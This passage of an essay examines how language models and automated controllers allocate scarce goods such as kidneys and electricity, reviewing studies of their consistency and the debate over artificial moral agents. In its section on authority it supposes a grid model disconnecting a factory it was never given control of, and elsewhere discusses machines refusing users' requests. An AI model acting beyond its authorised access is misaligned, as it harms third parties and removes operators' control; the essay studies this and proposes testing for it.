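It also matters who decides which attributes to leave out. In the kidney study, an attribute qualified if more people thought it should count than thought it should not. Criminal record passed by nine to four, and missed the final list only because so few people had mentioned it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that 30 people might have endorsed it if the question had asked about it directly. If a past crime should not affect someone's medical care, criminal record should be left out even when more people favour counting it than oppose it.

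Drinking is a less obvious example that did reach the final list. The researchers chose it as a behaviour that patients could potentially control. Someone who regards heavy drinking as an illness might say that the survey penalised patients twice for being ill, once for the drinking and again for its effect on their health. Others will reply that people who knowingly damage their kidneys have a weaker claim to a new one. Surveying more people would show how many hold each view, but not which view is right. If an attribute must not count, designers have to exclude it with a constraint before the survey begins, on some authority other than the survey, such as a law against discrimination.

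### Why ask people at all

Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, offers a modest defence of using human judgements as the standard despite all these faults, arguing mainly that the alternatives are worse. Engineers have precise and widely accepted mathematics for logic, probability and strategy, but nothing comparable for ethics. They also have no training environment rich enough for a machine to discover ethics by itself. He therefore considers learning from people perhaps the most promising approach for now.

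Even if a machine found the possible allocations in a kidney exchange, Conitzer argues, there would be too many for a committee to look through. The software would have to prepare a shortlist, and without a standard for comparing allocations, it might leave out the best ones. The town's controller has fewer options but only seconds to act. In both cases, people's judgements have to be in the system before the decision arises.

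Awad and colleagues recommend a computational version of reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which people revise their principles and their judgements of particular cases until the two fit together. For example, one volunteer in the food project noticed that he sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When he wrote a rule, he decided that size should not matter, and he then checked that decision against new pairs.

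The company could do this with the whole town. It would draw up a rule from the residents' answers, apply it to the last ten shortages and publish which streets would have lost power and for how long. Someone who had chosen quickly between two anonymous districts might choose differently after seeing that one street of electrically heated homes would have lost power in eight of the ten. The company could then collect new judgements and revise the rule, as long as it finished before winter.

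## How do current language models allocate scarce resources?

The company could also skip the survey and ask a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which district should lose power. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. The company wouldn't have to choose weights for cold, age or illness first. The model's answer would still reflect some priorities, but nobody has written them down, so researchers try to uncover them by giving models the same choices they give people.

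### Choosing between patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.3, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from Google. All five companies have since released newer models, so the results describe an earlier generation.

In the first experiment, each model chose which of two patients should get a kidney, for 14 pairs of patients repeated 60 times each. The patients differed in age, drinking before diagnosis and number of dependent children. The instructions said that the patient who did not get the kidney would probably die within a year. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models nearly always agreed with the majority of people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less reliably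 about dependants. When both patients were 32-year-old non-drinkers, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with one child over the one with two in 92% of its answers.

The second experiment reused the eight kinds of patient from the earlier kidney-exchange study and the answers of its 289 participants. Like the participants, every model ranked young, light drinkers first and old, heavy drinkers last. The models differed in how they ranked the four kinds in between. The table gives the share of comparisons each kind won.

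| Patient | Place in people's ranking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, frequent drinker, no other illness | 3rd | 60% | 72% | 57% | 43% |
| 70, rare drinker, no other illness | 4th | 58% | 47% | 72% | 68% |
| 30, frequent drinker, skin cancer in remission | 5th | 42% | 53% | 29% | 34% |
| 70, rare drinker, skin cancer in remission | 6th | 41% | 31% | 43% | 51% |

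Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the patients in the same order as people did. DeepSeek-R1 almost always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 almost always chose the lighter drinker, whatever else was true of the two patients. People also generally put age first, but they made exceptions, such as ranking a healthy 70-year-old light drinker above a 30-year-old heavy drinker who had had cancer. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 behaved more like the town's priority list, in which no lower item can outweigh the top one.

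Even these priorities depended on whether the models could see their earlier answers, as they could in the main experiment. When each comparison came in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age strictly first. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when choosing between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health, picked whichever one the question called Patient A.

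The order of the descriptions also affected the models' choices in the first experiment, mostly in comparisons involving dependants. Describing Patient B before Patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice in five of the 14 comparisons and GPT-4o's in one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices stayed the same under every variation the researchers tried, so not all language models have this weakness.

Dickerson and colleagues also tested models on comparisons that earlier researchers had designed to divide people. When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In the contested cases, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less weight to time already spent waiting. They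 also seldom treated having children as making up for a record of serious crime, though people sometimes did.

### Hesitation

When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, people used it in almost every comparison, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference to most models. Increasing the randomness of their answers made GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flip the coin almost every time, but also filled those answers with gibberish.

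The models were also much more uniform than people when there was no coin. On average, 17% of people disagreed with the majority in a comparison. Across 60 runs, eight of the models departed from their own usual choice in 0.2% to 6.3% of answers.

This uniformity may not be a fault. The 17% measures disagreement between people, and a hospital would not want its software to reproduce that disagreement by giving different answers for identical patients on different days. But a doctor who sees one confident recommendation can't tell that the public is split over it. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing several recommendations, each with a figure for how often it comes up. That would work only if the figures came from people's answers, since the models' own answers hardly vary.

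Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on examples of a task, changed the models' behaviour but did not fully solve the problem. The researchers used data from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 of each person's choices and tested them on the other ten. The best of the four, Alibaba's Qwen 3, predicted 77% of the choices correctly, up from 58% before fine-tuning. A decision tree, a far simpler program that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% with the same training data.

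None of the four models flipped a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they did so quite often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

Putting examples into the prompt worked even less well. After seeing 20 of one person's decisions, GPT-4o predicted that person's other 20 with 57% accuracy, down from 61% before. Decision trees fitted to the same 20 examples reached 77%, so the examples contained enough information to predict people's choices, but GPT-4o did not use it. An electricity company that wanted to reproduce its residents' judgements would have done better with the simpler decision trees, whose rules it could also read.

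### Dividing several goods

A single kidney can't be shared, so the models in those experiments couldn't compromise. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to find the fairest way to divide several items. They gave each model each problem 100 times.

One example shows how many meanings "fairest" can have. The first person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

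| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | Largest total |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The worse-off person does as well as possible |
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | Equal benefit |
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 and 40 | No envy |

An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. The equal division is not envy-free, because the first person would prefer item 1 to item 3. It also leaves item 2 unused, and the envy-free division in the last row leaves item 3 unused.

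In problems taken from an earlier study, human participants often chose the most equal division, even if it left someone envious of another person's share. The models rarely chose it unless it was also envy-free. When there was money to divide as well as items, people used it to make the result more equal, but only GPT-4o among the models did much of this.

When the researchers instead listed the possible divisions and asked for the fairest one, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal. They may have been bad at working out an equal division themselves, in which case the earlier result reflects their arithmetic more than their priorities. Either way, a company that asked such a model to draw up a plan for power cuts could get a less equal plan than if it had asked the model to choose the fairest from a list. When the instructions did not mention fairness, the models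 tended to maximise the total.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent evidence, although its models judged a share rather than allocating anything. In each question, four pirates divided ten pieces of treasure. The researchers told the model what each piece was worth to it and which pieces it would receive, then asked whether its share was acceptable or it wanted to swap. They compared seven models with 150 people who had answered the same questions. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 agreed most often, at 67%, and DeepSeek-R1 least often, at 55%.

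The models were generally less likely than people to accept their share as fair. The next table shows the rates for people and three of the models, counting a decision not to swap as acceptance.

| | Asked whether the share was acceptable | Offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

The change in wording had a large effect on people and Phi-4, little effect on GPT-5.6-Terra, and the opposite effect on DeepSeek-R1. Newer models may therefore be less sensitive to this particular change, but GPT-5.6-Terra's judgements were no closer to people's than Phi-4's were.

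When a swap would have left neither pirate worse off, the models made it more than 80% of the time, while people made it less than half the time. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left them worse off, which most of the models never did. If households used such a model to bargain over a shared battery, it might find useful trades they would have missed. It might also hold out for a perfectly fair share when none exists, and reject an offer the household would have been content with. Han and colleagues warn that such strictness would harm the people the system serves.

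Fine-tuning was less successful here than with the kidneys. Phi-4 mostly learned to give the most common human answer, and Google's Gemma 3 became much less accurate on the questions about swaps. The pirates differed only in what they wanted, and none was cold or ill, so the experiment cannot show how GPT-5.6-Terra would weigh a need for heating against an equal share.

### What a score can measure

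LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that a figure such as 61% measures how closely a machine follows majority opinion, not how ethical its decisions are. A benchmark is a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks work for image recognition because each picture has a correct label, but a moral dilemma has no agreed answer, so researchers use the majority's opinion in its place.

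LaCroix takes most of his examples from driverless cars. Some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine survey later proposed automating such decisions by combining the survey answers. He objects that this infers what ought to happen from what people prefer. For example, a model tested against the kidney-exchange survey might score higher by considering a patient's criminal record, but that would not make it right to refuse someone a kidney over an old conviction.

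His objection is convincing against anyone who would call the highest-scoring model the most ethical, but the tests are still useful. If an allocator is supposed to act for a particular group, its designers need to know how often it departs from that group's judgements, even if the group is sometimes wrong. Comparisons that nearly everyone answers the same way can also serve as a basic check, because wrong answers to them would need a very good explanation.

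Philosophers may never settle whether a patient's age should count for more than their drinking, but being called Patient A is plainly no reason to receive a kidney. Testing whether a model's choice changes when the labels are swapped can therefore reveal a defect even if no one knows which patient should be chosen.

### Giving the same answer twice

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), a study of homelessness services in St Louis, Missouri, found that whether a language model judges consistently is a separate matter from whether it agrees with people. Households there answer a questionnaire about matters such as where they usually sleep, and a scoring system turns the answers into a measure of vulnerability. The researchers gave real questionnaires from 2021 to 2024 to several language models, which they ran on their own computers to keep the records confidential. The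 models compared households two at a time, and the researchers combined these comparisons into a ranking.

The rankings varied greatly from one run to the next, and they also differed between models and from the official scores. The models were worse than the official scores at predicting whom caseworkers had helped, though the scores did not predict this well either. A ranking that differs from the scores isn't necessarily wrong, since critics say the scoring system is biased and oversimplifies people's needs. Variation between runs of the same model is much harder to defend, because a family's place in the queue then depends on which run the office happened to keep.

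But in a simpler experiment with ten pairs of households, the models' choices broadly resembled those of 458 members of the public. A company that tested a model only on pairs like these could conclude that the model was ready for use and discover the unstable rankings later.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, distinguish inconsistency within a run from inconsistency between runs. Suppose a model compares five households, a to e. It puts a above all the others and e below them, but it also prefers b to c, c to d, and d to b. No ranking can fit those last three answers, so the order of b, c and d will depend on how the software happens to break the circle. The researchers measure this with the coefficient of consistency, ζ (zeta):

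ζ = 1 − (number of circles) / (largest possible number of circles)

Five households can produce at most five such circles, so one circle gives a ζ of 0.8. A model with no circles scores 1.

For differences between runs, the researchers use Kendall's τ (tau):

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Five households make ten pairs. If two runs put eight pairs in the same order and two in the opposite order, τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

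A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A program that shuffled the households at random before each run, then answered every question from the shuffled list, would have a perfect ζ and a τ near zero. Pokharel and colleagues found a milder version of this when they tested Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on records from homelessness services and emergency departments. Llama always had the highest ζ, while Qwen had the highest τ. An office that chose a model by ζ alone would have picked Llama, although its rankings changed more between runs than Qwen's.

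Neither measure can detect consistent unfairness. A model that placed disabled applicants last in every comparison on every run could score perfectly on both.

### Keeping to its authority

A model's answers could match the residents' and never vary, yet the model could still do something nobody had authorised. Suppose the company lets a model choose whether to cut off Northside or Southside. The model instead keeps both districts supplied by disconnecting a factory, although the company never gave it control of the factory's line. Many residents might approve, but the model had no authority to make that decision, and the factory may have been running equipment that was dangerous to stop suddenly.

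The allocation experiments could not have revealed a problem like this, because the models in them could only return an answer and could not operate any equipment. The studies also contain no evidence of a language model making live allocation decisions in infrastructure, since the patients and pirates were hypothetical and the St Louis households had already been through the system.

The company could test for it with records of past shortages and a simulated control panel. The panel would have a few switches that the model is instructed not to use, including one that would end the shortage immediately. If the model used that switch even occasionally, it should not be connected to the grid. Avoiding the switch in a thousand simulated shortages would still not prove that the model is safe.

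## Are there good reasons to give machines moral judgement?

Even if a model passed all these tests, that would not show that the company needed one. A written list of cuts costs less, and residents can read it. People who want machines to weigh moral considerations have to explain what such machines are for. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined seven reasons that machine ethicists had given and rejected all of them. They argued that anyone who wants to build an artificial moral agent must offer a better reason, but they did not claim to prove that nobody should ever build one.

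Two detailed replies followed. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight machine ethicists and commentators often disagreed with one another and sometimes sided with the critics. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defended artificial moral agents for some tasks but not others.

The dispute continues, and neither side has clearly won. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, discusses ten papers published between 2017 and 2024. It counts one in favour of such machines (Formosa and Ryan's), two against and seven neutral. A single reviewer found the papers, partly by following citations, so these counts don't show how opinion divides across the field.

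### The moral-role dilemma

Some machine ethicists have called moral machines a technological necessity, or at least inevitable in a weak sense. They argue that because robots are moving into hospitals, care homes and armies, where their actions can hurt people, the robots will have to reason about those actions. The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz goes further, arguing that any ordinary situation can become morally charged because whatever a robot does or fails to do may harm somebody.

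Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that if the possibility of harm were enough reason to make a machine a moral agent, every household appliance would have to become one. A kettle can scald its owner, and a fridge with an internet connection can leak personal data.

They distinguish between working in a morally charged setting and having a moral role, where the machine's task includes making the moral decision. A therapy dog in a care home works among vulnerable people. Its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

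Their main example is Corti, software that analyses emergency calls for patterns in the caller's breathing and speech that tend to accompany a heart attack, and reports them to the operator. Somebody's life may depend on the call, but Corti has no moral role because the operator decides what to do and bears the responsibility.

The example undercuts the claim that moral machines are inevitable. If the claim is that machines in such settings will inevitably receive moral roles, Corti counts against it, because Corti is useful without one. If the claim is only that machines will inevitably work in such settings, it is true but does not force anyone to build an artificial moral agent, since hospitals already contain microwaves and coffee machines, which need no moral reasoning.

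The best reply comes from the philosopher Fabio Fossa, a co-author of Poulsen's. He points out that Corti is not autonomous, because it only helps a person finish a task. If an emergency service automated the operator's whole job, including the decision to send an ambulance, the machine would take over whatever moral judgement the operator used to exercise. On Fossa's account, the moral role comes with the task, so people who automate the task can either ignore its moral side or design for it.

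Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could agree with all this and still advise the service not to automate the whole job. Fossa accepts that people could forbid it, though he doubts that purely moral considerations would guide them. Other contributors concede more. Alan Winfield, who has built simple ethical robots, agrees outright that machines with explicit moral reasoning are not inevitable. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson say they predicted only that machines whose actions matter ethically would become common.

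Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, add that even machines that already exist need not be used. A government that has landmines, for example, has no duty to lay them.

Reiter and colleagues report the criticism that people who call a technology inevitable ignore the power of laws, public resistance and culture to redirect it. But they list successes that they think show a need for moral machines: software that helps nurses judge how urgent a case is, a program called COMPAS that advises American judges, and Waymo's driverless cars. These examples seem to suggest the opposite. The nurses' software and COMPAS advise a person, as Corti does. Waymo's cars act on their own, but if they already succeed without being artificial moral agents, their success is poor evidence that cars need to be.

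### A controller with seconds to act

The dilemma is less convincing for the town's controller, which is designed only to keep demand below supply. In a January shortage, it will still leave either one district without heat or the other without light, even though nobody gave it a moral role and, by the reasoning about coffee machines, it should therefore need nothing new.

People can "delegate" a moral role to a machine in two senses. In the first, somebody deliberately hands over the moral decision. Nobody did that with the controller, so it has no moral role in this sense, but no person has made the decision either. In the second, a machine has a moral role whenever its output determines who is harmed. In this sense, the controller has had one since the company connected it to the switches, whether or not anybody noticed.

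Even so, the controller does not necessarily need moral judgement, because people can make the decision beforehand. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, defends this approach, which is called operational morality. The designers turn their principles into rules that specify an action for each set of facts, so the machine only has to establish the facts. Rosas thinks such rules are enough wherever the range of facts and moral considerations is limited. He would also use them for unavoidable car crashes, where he wants the law to constrain the car's programming.

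The town council could adopt four rules of this kind:

1. Never disconnect the hospital.
2. On freezing nights, spare the district with more electrically heated homes.
3. On other nights, cut off the district with fewer homes.
4. After two hours, switch the cut to the other district.

The controller could apply these almost instantly, but the council would have made the moral decision. Such a machine is not an artificial moral agent, but it also differs from the coffee machine, because the council had to weigh cold homes against dark ones before anyone could build it. The dilemma is only about whether the machine has a moral role, so it leaves out whether anybody has done the moral thinking.

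Fixed rules can handle a large number of possible cases. With twenty districts, there are more than a million combinations of lines that the controller could cut, but a points formula can rank them all. Fixed rules fail when something matters that nobody thought to include. Suppose 300 people driven from their homes by a flood are sleeping in an electrically heated school in Northside. The council's rules count homes, so the controller cuts off Northside and the school goes cold. A controller that weighed moral considerations might spare the school, but only if it received the emergency services' reports and could work out what they meant for a power cut.

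A power cut also differs from a car crash in that people can often undo it before it does much harm. An operator who learns about the school ten minutes later can reconnect Northside and cut off Southside instead. The need for speed therefore justifies an automatic first cut, but not letting the machine judge who should be without power an hour later. The worst failures would do their harm within the first ten minutes, for example to somebody whose ventilator has no battery. To protect such people, the company needs a list of their addresses more than a machine with moral judgement.

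### Speed, scale and cost

Conitzer, who argued that a kidney exchange has too many possible allocations for a committee to compare, gives six more reasons why people might automate moral decisions. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers in any of his examples. For each reason he asks what could go wrong, and the answer depends largely on whether people can check the machine's decisions.

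| Reason to automate | Example | Can people check the decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A driverless car must brake hard or swerve | Not before the harm occurs |
| Scale | Software decides which of millions of users see a sensitive advertisement | Yes, by reviewing a sample |
| Better predictions | Software proposes a treatment for a patient | Not well, if nobody understands its reasons |
| A transparent process | An exchange commits itself to software that matches kidneys | Yes, but overruling the software weakens the commitment |
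| Poor human judgement | Software holds back an email that a drunk user would regret | Sometimes, by asking another person |
| Cost | A health hotline decides which callers reach a human adviser | Yes, by reviewing a sample |

Formosa and Ryan rely most on speed. In their example, a car must either hit a tree and kill its passenger or continue and kill a child. A human driver would have no time for moral thought and would react by instinct, but a computer could take moral considerations into account. They conclude that the machine could act better than a person here. But the computer could do so by following a rule that a legislature had debated for a year, so the example shows that moral considerations should shape the car's behaviour, not that the car must weigh them itself.

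Speed also matters for fewer allocation systems than the car example suggests. Automatic relays on a power grid must act almost at once, but Stanford could have taken another day over its vaccine list, and Arkansas did not need to make home-care decisions within seconds. If systems like these last two need automated judgement, the reason must be the number of decisions or the cost of making them.

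When there are too many decisions to review individually, Conitzer suggests reviewing a sample from time to time, and more often when each decision matters more. Suppose Arkansas had reviewed one in twenty of its roughly 8,800 home-care cases. Officials would have checked 440 people's hours. They might have found that the formula gave too few hours to everyone with a certain condition, and one correction would then have helped them all. But a person whose circumstances were unlike anyone else's would have had only a 5% chance of being reviewed.

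Conitzer's hotline example shows that saving money can create a new moral decision. The callers might all do better with a well-trained person, but the government wants to spend less, so the software has to decide who gets one of the few human advisers. He points out that the savings could pay for other things, such as preventive health campaigns. The government decides whether to spend them that way, and even if it does, a caller who needed an adviser and did not get one may gain nothing.

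### When a safe machine is not enough

Scheutz also claims that the only way to minimise harm is to build robots that can detect and resolve morally charged situations the way people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people have long lived with dangerous machines without teaching them ethics. Engineers put guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and people don't normally use a barbecue indoors or a chainsaw in a nursery. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins favour safety features and limits on where robots are used over moral reasoning. They also object to describing safety as morality, because ethics covers much more than avoiding injury and the word "moral" invites users to think that a robot cares about them.

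Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only has to be safe. They think safety is not enough in three kinds of case, provided that it would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable to ask a person:

- Doing nothing would allow harm. A merely safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not pull anyone out either.
- One person's safety conflicts with another's, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everybody.
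- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient decides not to take a medicine.

In the town's power shortage, keeping some people safe puts others at risk. A guard or sensor cannot resolve this conflict, because every switch that would prevent a collapse leaves somebody without power.

However, more equipment might remove the conflict. In one of Winfield's experiments, a robot tried to stop other figures from falling into a hole and could not save them all. Critics said that it needed to be more capable, not more ethical. Much of what the town needs is also greater capability. A battery that could supply 10 megawatts for two hours would keep both districts connected for that time, which moral reasoning could not do. Formosa and Ryan accept that capability helps, but point out that some conflicts will remain. In the town, the conflict would return after two hours if the generator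 took five hours to repair.

Sison and Redín argue that machines face such conflicts only because people allow it. The law could require a human in charge of triage and of driverless cars, and a barrier or a separate rescue robot could deal with the river. Their argument is persuasive for triage, since a hospital can give the job to a nurse, but less so for the grid. If the town banned the controller, the shortage would still force someone to choose between districts, and an operator who took too long could lose the whole network.

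Formosa and Ryan still establish less than they claim. A robotic triage nurse could follow a priority order that the hospital had published, just as the controller could follow the council's rules. Their case is stronger when the right action depends on what one person wants. Fossa imagines a gravely ill woman, still of sound mind, who decides to stop eating. A robot that kept feeding her without injuring her would be safe but would seriously wrong her. A rule could require the robot to stop when she refused, but she might refuse out of despair or because she had misunderstood a question, and all the signs of that are hard to list in advance.

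Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, suggests a compromise. An autonomous wheelchair stops whenever its sensors detect an obstacle close ahead. Within that limit, it may let an impatient user take control and move around more freely, but it takes the controls back if the user is about to hit something. The machine's moral decisions cannot override safety, much as an allocator must satisfy its constraints before doing anything else. This works for the wheelchair because safety can reasonably take priority over a wish to go faster, but it does not help in the town, where safety is at stake in both districts.

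### Complexity and restricted settings

Wallach, Allen and others also argued that a complex machine needs some moral competence of its own, because its designers cannot foresee every situation it will meet.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict where such machines work. Nobody could predict the moves of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, but they hurt no one because AlphaGo only played Go. In a stricter version of this idea, which Robbins later called envelopment, people should know a system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. A dishwasher, for instance, washes dishes inside a box, where it cannot hit anybody.

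For driverless cars, the box would be a set of roads with special markings and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this could lead to avoidable deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers, because people everywhere else would still have to rely on human drivers. The roads would not be free of surprises either, since a car could break down in front of another or an animal could get through the fence.

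An electricity controller is already easy to envelop, since it can only open and close certain switches, and its designers can know exactly which ones. But AlphaGo's restrictions work because they allow only harmless moves, whereas every effective move available to the controller hurts someone. Keeping the factory's switch out of its reach would usefully prevent it from doing what nobody had authorised, but would not help it choose between Northside and Southside.

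Complexity is a weak reason for adding moral judgement. Winfield says that all robots behave somewhat unpredictably because the world is unpredictable, so complexity is no special reason to build moral machines. Rosas thinks that moral competence becomes necessary only when a machine can learn about any subject and move freely through the world, which a grid controller cannot do. Sison and Redín add that moral machines would bring complexity of their own. If a company cannot predict how its controller will behave, it could try a simpler controller before adding a moral reasoning module, whose behaviour it would also have to predict.

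### Trust and misuse

Machine ethicists have hoped that people would trust a machine more if it had moral constraints. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the public would be trusting the algorithm, its designers or the design process, and what would have to be revealed about each to justify that trust. They also find it inconsistent to describe a machine as too unpredictable to program in advance while asking people to trust it.

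The philosopher Erica Neely replies, in Poulsen and colleagues' collection, that people trust one another without being perfectly consistent or transparent. Her reply removes the inconsistency but does not show that moral reasoning would increase trust. Formosa and Ryan think moral reasoning could increase or reduce trust, depending on how people design and use the machine, and conclude that trust is not a reason for or against building one. Winfield wants field trials before anybody relies on the claim that moral reasoning increases trust. Trust also has limited value as a goal, since people may accept a technology they ought to reject.

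Some also hope that a moral machine would refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who tries to escape from a violent partner after a few drinks, but whose car will not start if the driver has been drinking. They also imagine an elderly person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They think it is unclear what the machine should do in either case, and they worry about machines that restrict people's freedom.

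Formosa and Ryan draw the opposite conclusion from the car example. An ordinary alcohol lock cannot consider the woman's danger, so a car that could might do better. They also say that a human relative would usually fetch the wine, because adults may make unhealthy choices. Poulsen would keep moral reasoning out of the lock, because its main purpose is safety and either decision could lead to a death. Neely thinks that preventing misuse is a bad reason to build moral machines, and that the right response to the request for wine depends on what the robot is for. A robot that the owner uses as an extra pair of hands should bring the glass. A care robot, which the owner has accepted to improve their health, probably should not, though in a hospice it might.

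When a controller allocates resources among many people, refusing one person's instructions may protect the others. Suppose a mayor orders the controller to cut off the districts that voted against her. A controller with moral judgement might refuse, but so would one that accepted changes to its priority rules only after a public council vote. The vote requirement is easier to test than moral judgement, and it works without the controller having to understand the mayor's motives.

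A machine's moral rules can be tampered with. Winfield and a colleague found that changing less than one line of code turned their ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one. A list of power cuts can be tampered with too, but an official can compare the stored list with the published one. A slight change to how a controller weighs cold against the number of people affected would be harder to notice.

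### Better and more consistent judgement

The most ambitious reason is that machines could come to reason about morality better than people do. The computer scientist James Gips suggested in the 1990s that a robot could live as a moral saint, which few people manage. Others point out that machines do not get tired, lose their tempers or favour their relatives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that military robots would not rape or pillage.

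Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone could tell whether a machine was better at moral judgement than people without already knowing the moral truth. If it reached new moral conclusions, people would have to take them on faith. They add that good moral judgement may need emotions, which machines lack, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them.

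Rosas thinks the demand for known moral truths brings philosophical scepticism into a practical question. Few people doubt that human rights matter, even if they disagree about what to do when rights conflict. We can also recognise some improvements without a complete theory of ethics. An operator who spares his mother's street from cuts in every shortage does worse than one who does not, and a machine has no family to favour. But a printed list of cuts would avoid that fault too, so the example shows only that machines can lack certain human weaknesses. Winfield, who has tested some of the few robots with any explicit moral reasoning, says that they are in no sense better at it than people.

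Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that consistency benefits the public only if people know the moral truths in advance. That seems too strong. If two families have the same needs and an office gives one of them twice as much help, the other has a fair complaint even if nobody knows the ideal amount. But a consistent mistake affects the same people every time. Suppose the town ought to spare Southside in twenty shortages. Tired operators might get five wrong, while a controller with a faulty record of Southside's heating might get all twenty wrong, although a single correction to the record would fix this.

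Conitzer makes a related case for a transparent process. A policy that people set in advance is easier to check for bias than a series of individual decisions, and a program cannot be bribed to favour a patient, as a person matching kidneys might be. Letting people overrule the software would bring back some of that danger, but forbidding it would leave the software's errors in place. He suggests allowing it only if a large majority of a panel agrees. That could work for a housing waiting list but would be too slow for the first minutes of a power shortage.

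These are good reasons for settling a policy in advance, but they do not favour a machine that forms its own moral judgements over one that applies a published rule. They may even count against letting the machine judge. Language models ranked homeless households differently from one run to the next, so a machine's judgement is not necessarily consistent. A bribe to whoever sets the weights could also still work.

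The final reason is that people might learn something about ethics. Gips hoped that programming ethical theories into computers would expose the assumptions behind them and teach people to behave better. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people seldom reason by applying ethical theories, so programming the theories would reveal little about human morality. Formosa and Ryan answer by citing the Andersons' claim that one of their programs derived a previously unstated principle of medical ethics from experts' judgements. That result is useful if it holds up, but researchers can produce it in a laboratory without connecting anything to a hospital or a power grid. It is therefore a reason to do the research, but has little bearing on whether to use the machines.

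### The proposed halt

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on commercialising robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. This would protect the public while letting academics continue to study the subject. The proposal is narrower than a ban on machine ethics, and a defender of the field could support it.

Winfield replied in 2019 that there was nothing to halt, because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed and no company had started to develop them for sale. His answer is now out of date, since companies sell access to language models that will choose between two kidney patients when asked. It is unclear, though, whether the moratorium would cover these models. It applies to machines whose makers claim they reason ethically, so a company could drop the claim and sell the same software. A simple controller that followed the council's four rules, on the other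 hand, might be covered if its maker advertised it as reasoning ethically.

There is also a presumption in favour of allowing sales of such machines, because free societies generally let people make and buy things unless somebody shows a sufficient reason to stop them. If the main worry is that the word "moral" misleads customers, a law on honest labelling would deal with it and restrict their freedom less than a ban. Adults who understand that a robot has no feelings may still want one that takes their values into account. The chance that a machine will meet a hard case doesn't normally justify a ban either, since few people would outlaw alcohol locks on cars because one might someday trap a woman in danger.

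This case is much stronger for household robots than for allocators. Somebody who buys a care robot takes most of the risk and can switch it off. When an electricity company buys a controller, its tenants take the risk, and a household in Southside cannot choose another grid. Honest labelling would tell tenants about the controller but would not let them refuse it. A town therefore has reason to demand more of the company than a shop demands of a robot manufacturer, such as public consultation and trials on past shortages before the controller is used. Winfield is sceptical about using moral machines at all, but says they would need such consultation and closer regulation than other robots.

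Sison and Redín agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that nobody needs artificial moral agents, but they consider the practical arguments on both sides too shallow. Following Aristotle, they hold that a moral agent must be able to act voluntarily, and that a machine cannot, because its goals come from outside it and it does not understand them. If they are right, an artificial moral agent cannot exist, however good the engineering. The controller would be a tool, and the people behind it would deserve the praise or blame for its cuts. Those people could still give it the council's rules or let it calculate a different order of cuts for each shortage, and they would have to answer for either choice.

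## Can a machine's output be a moral judgement at all?

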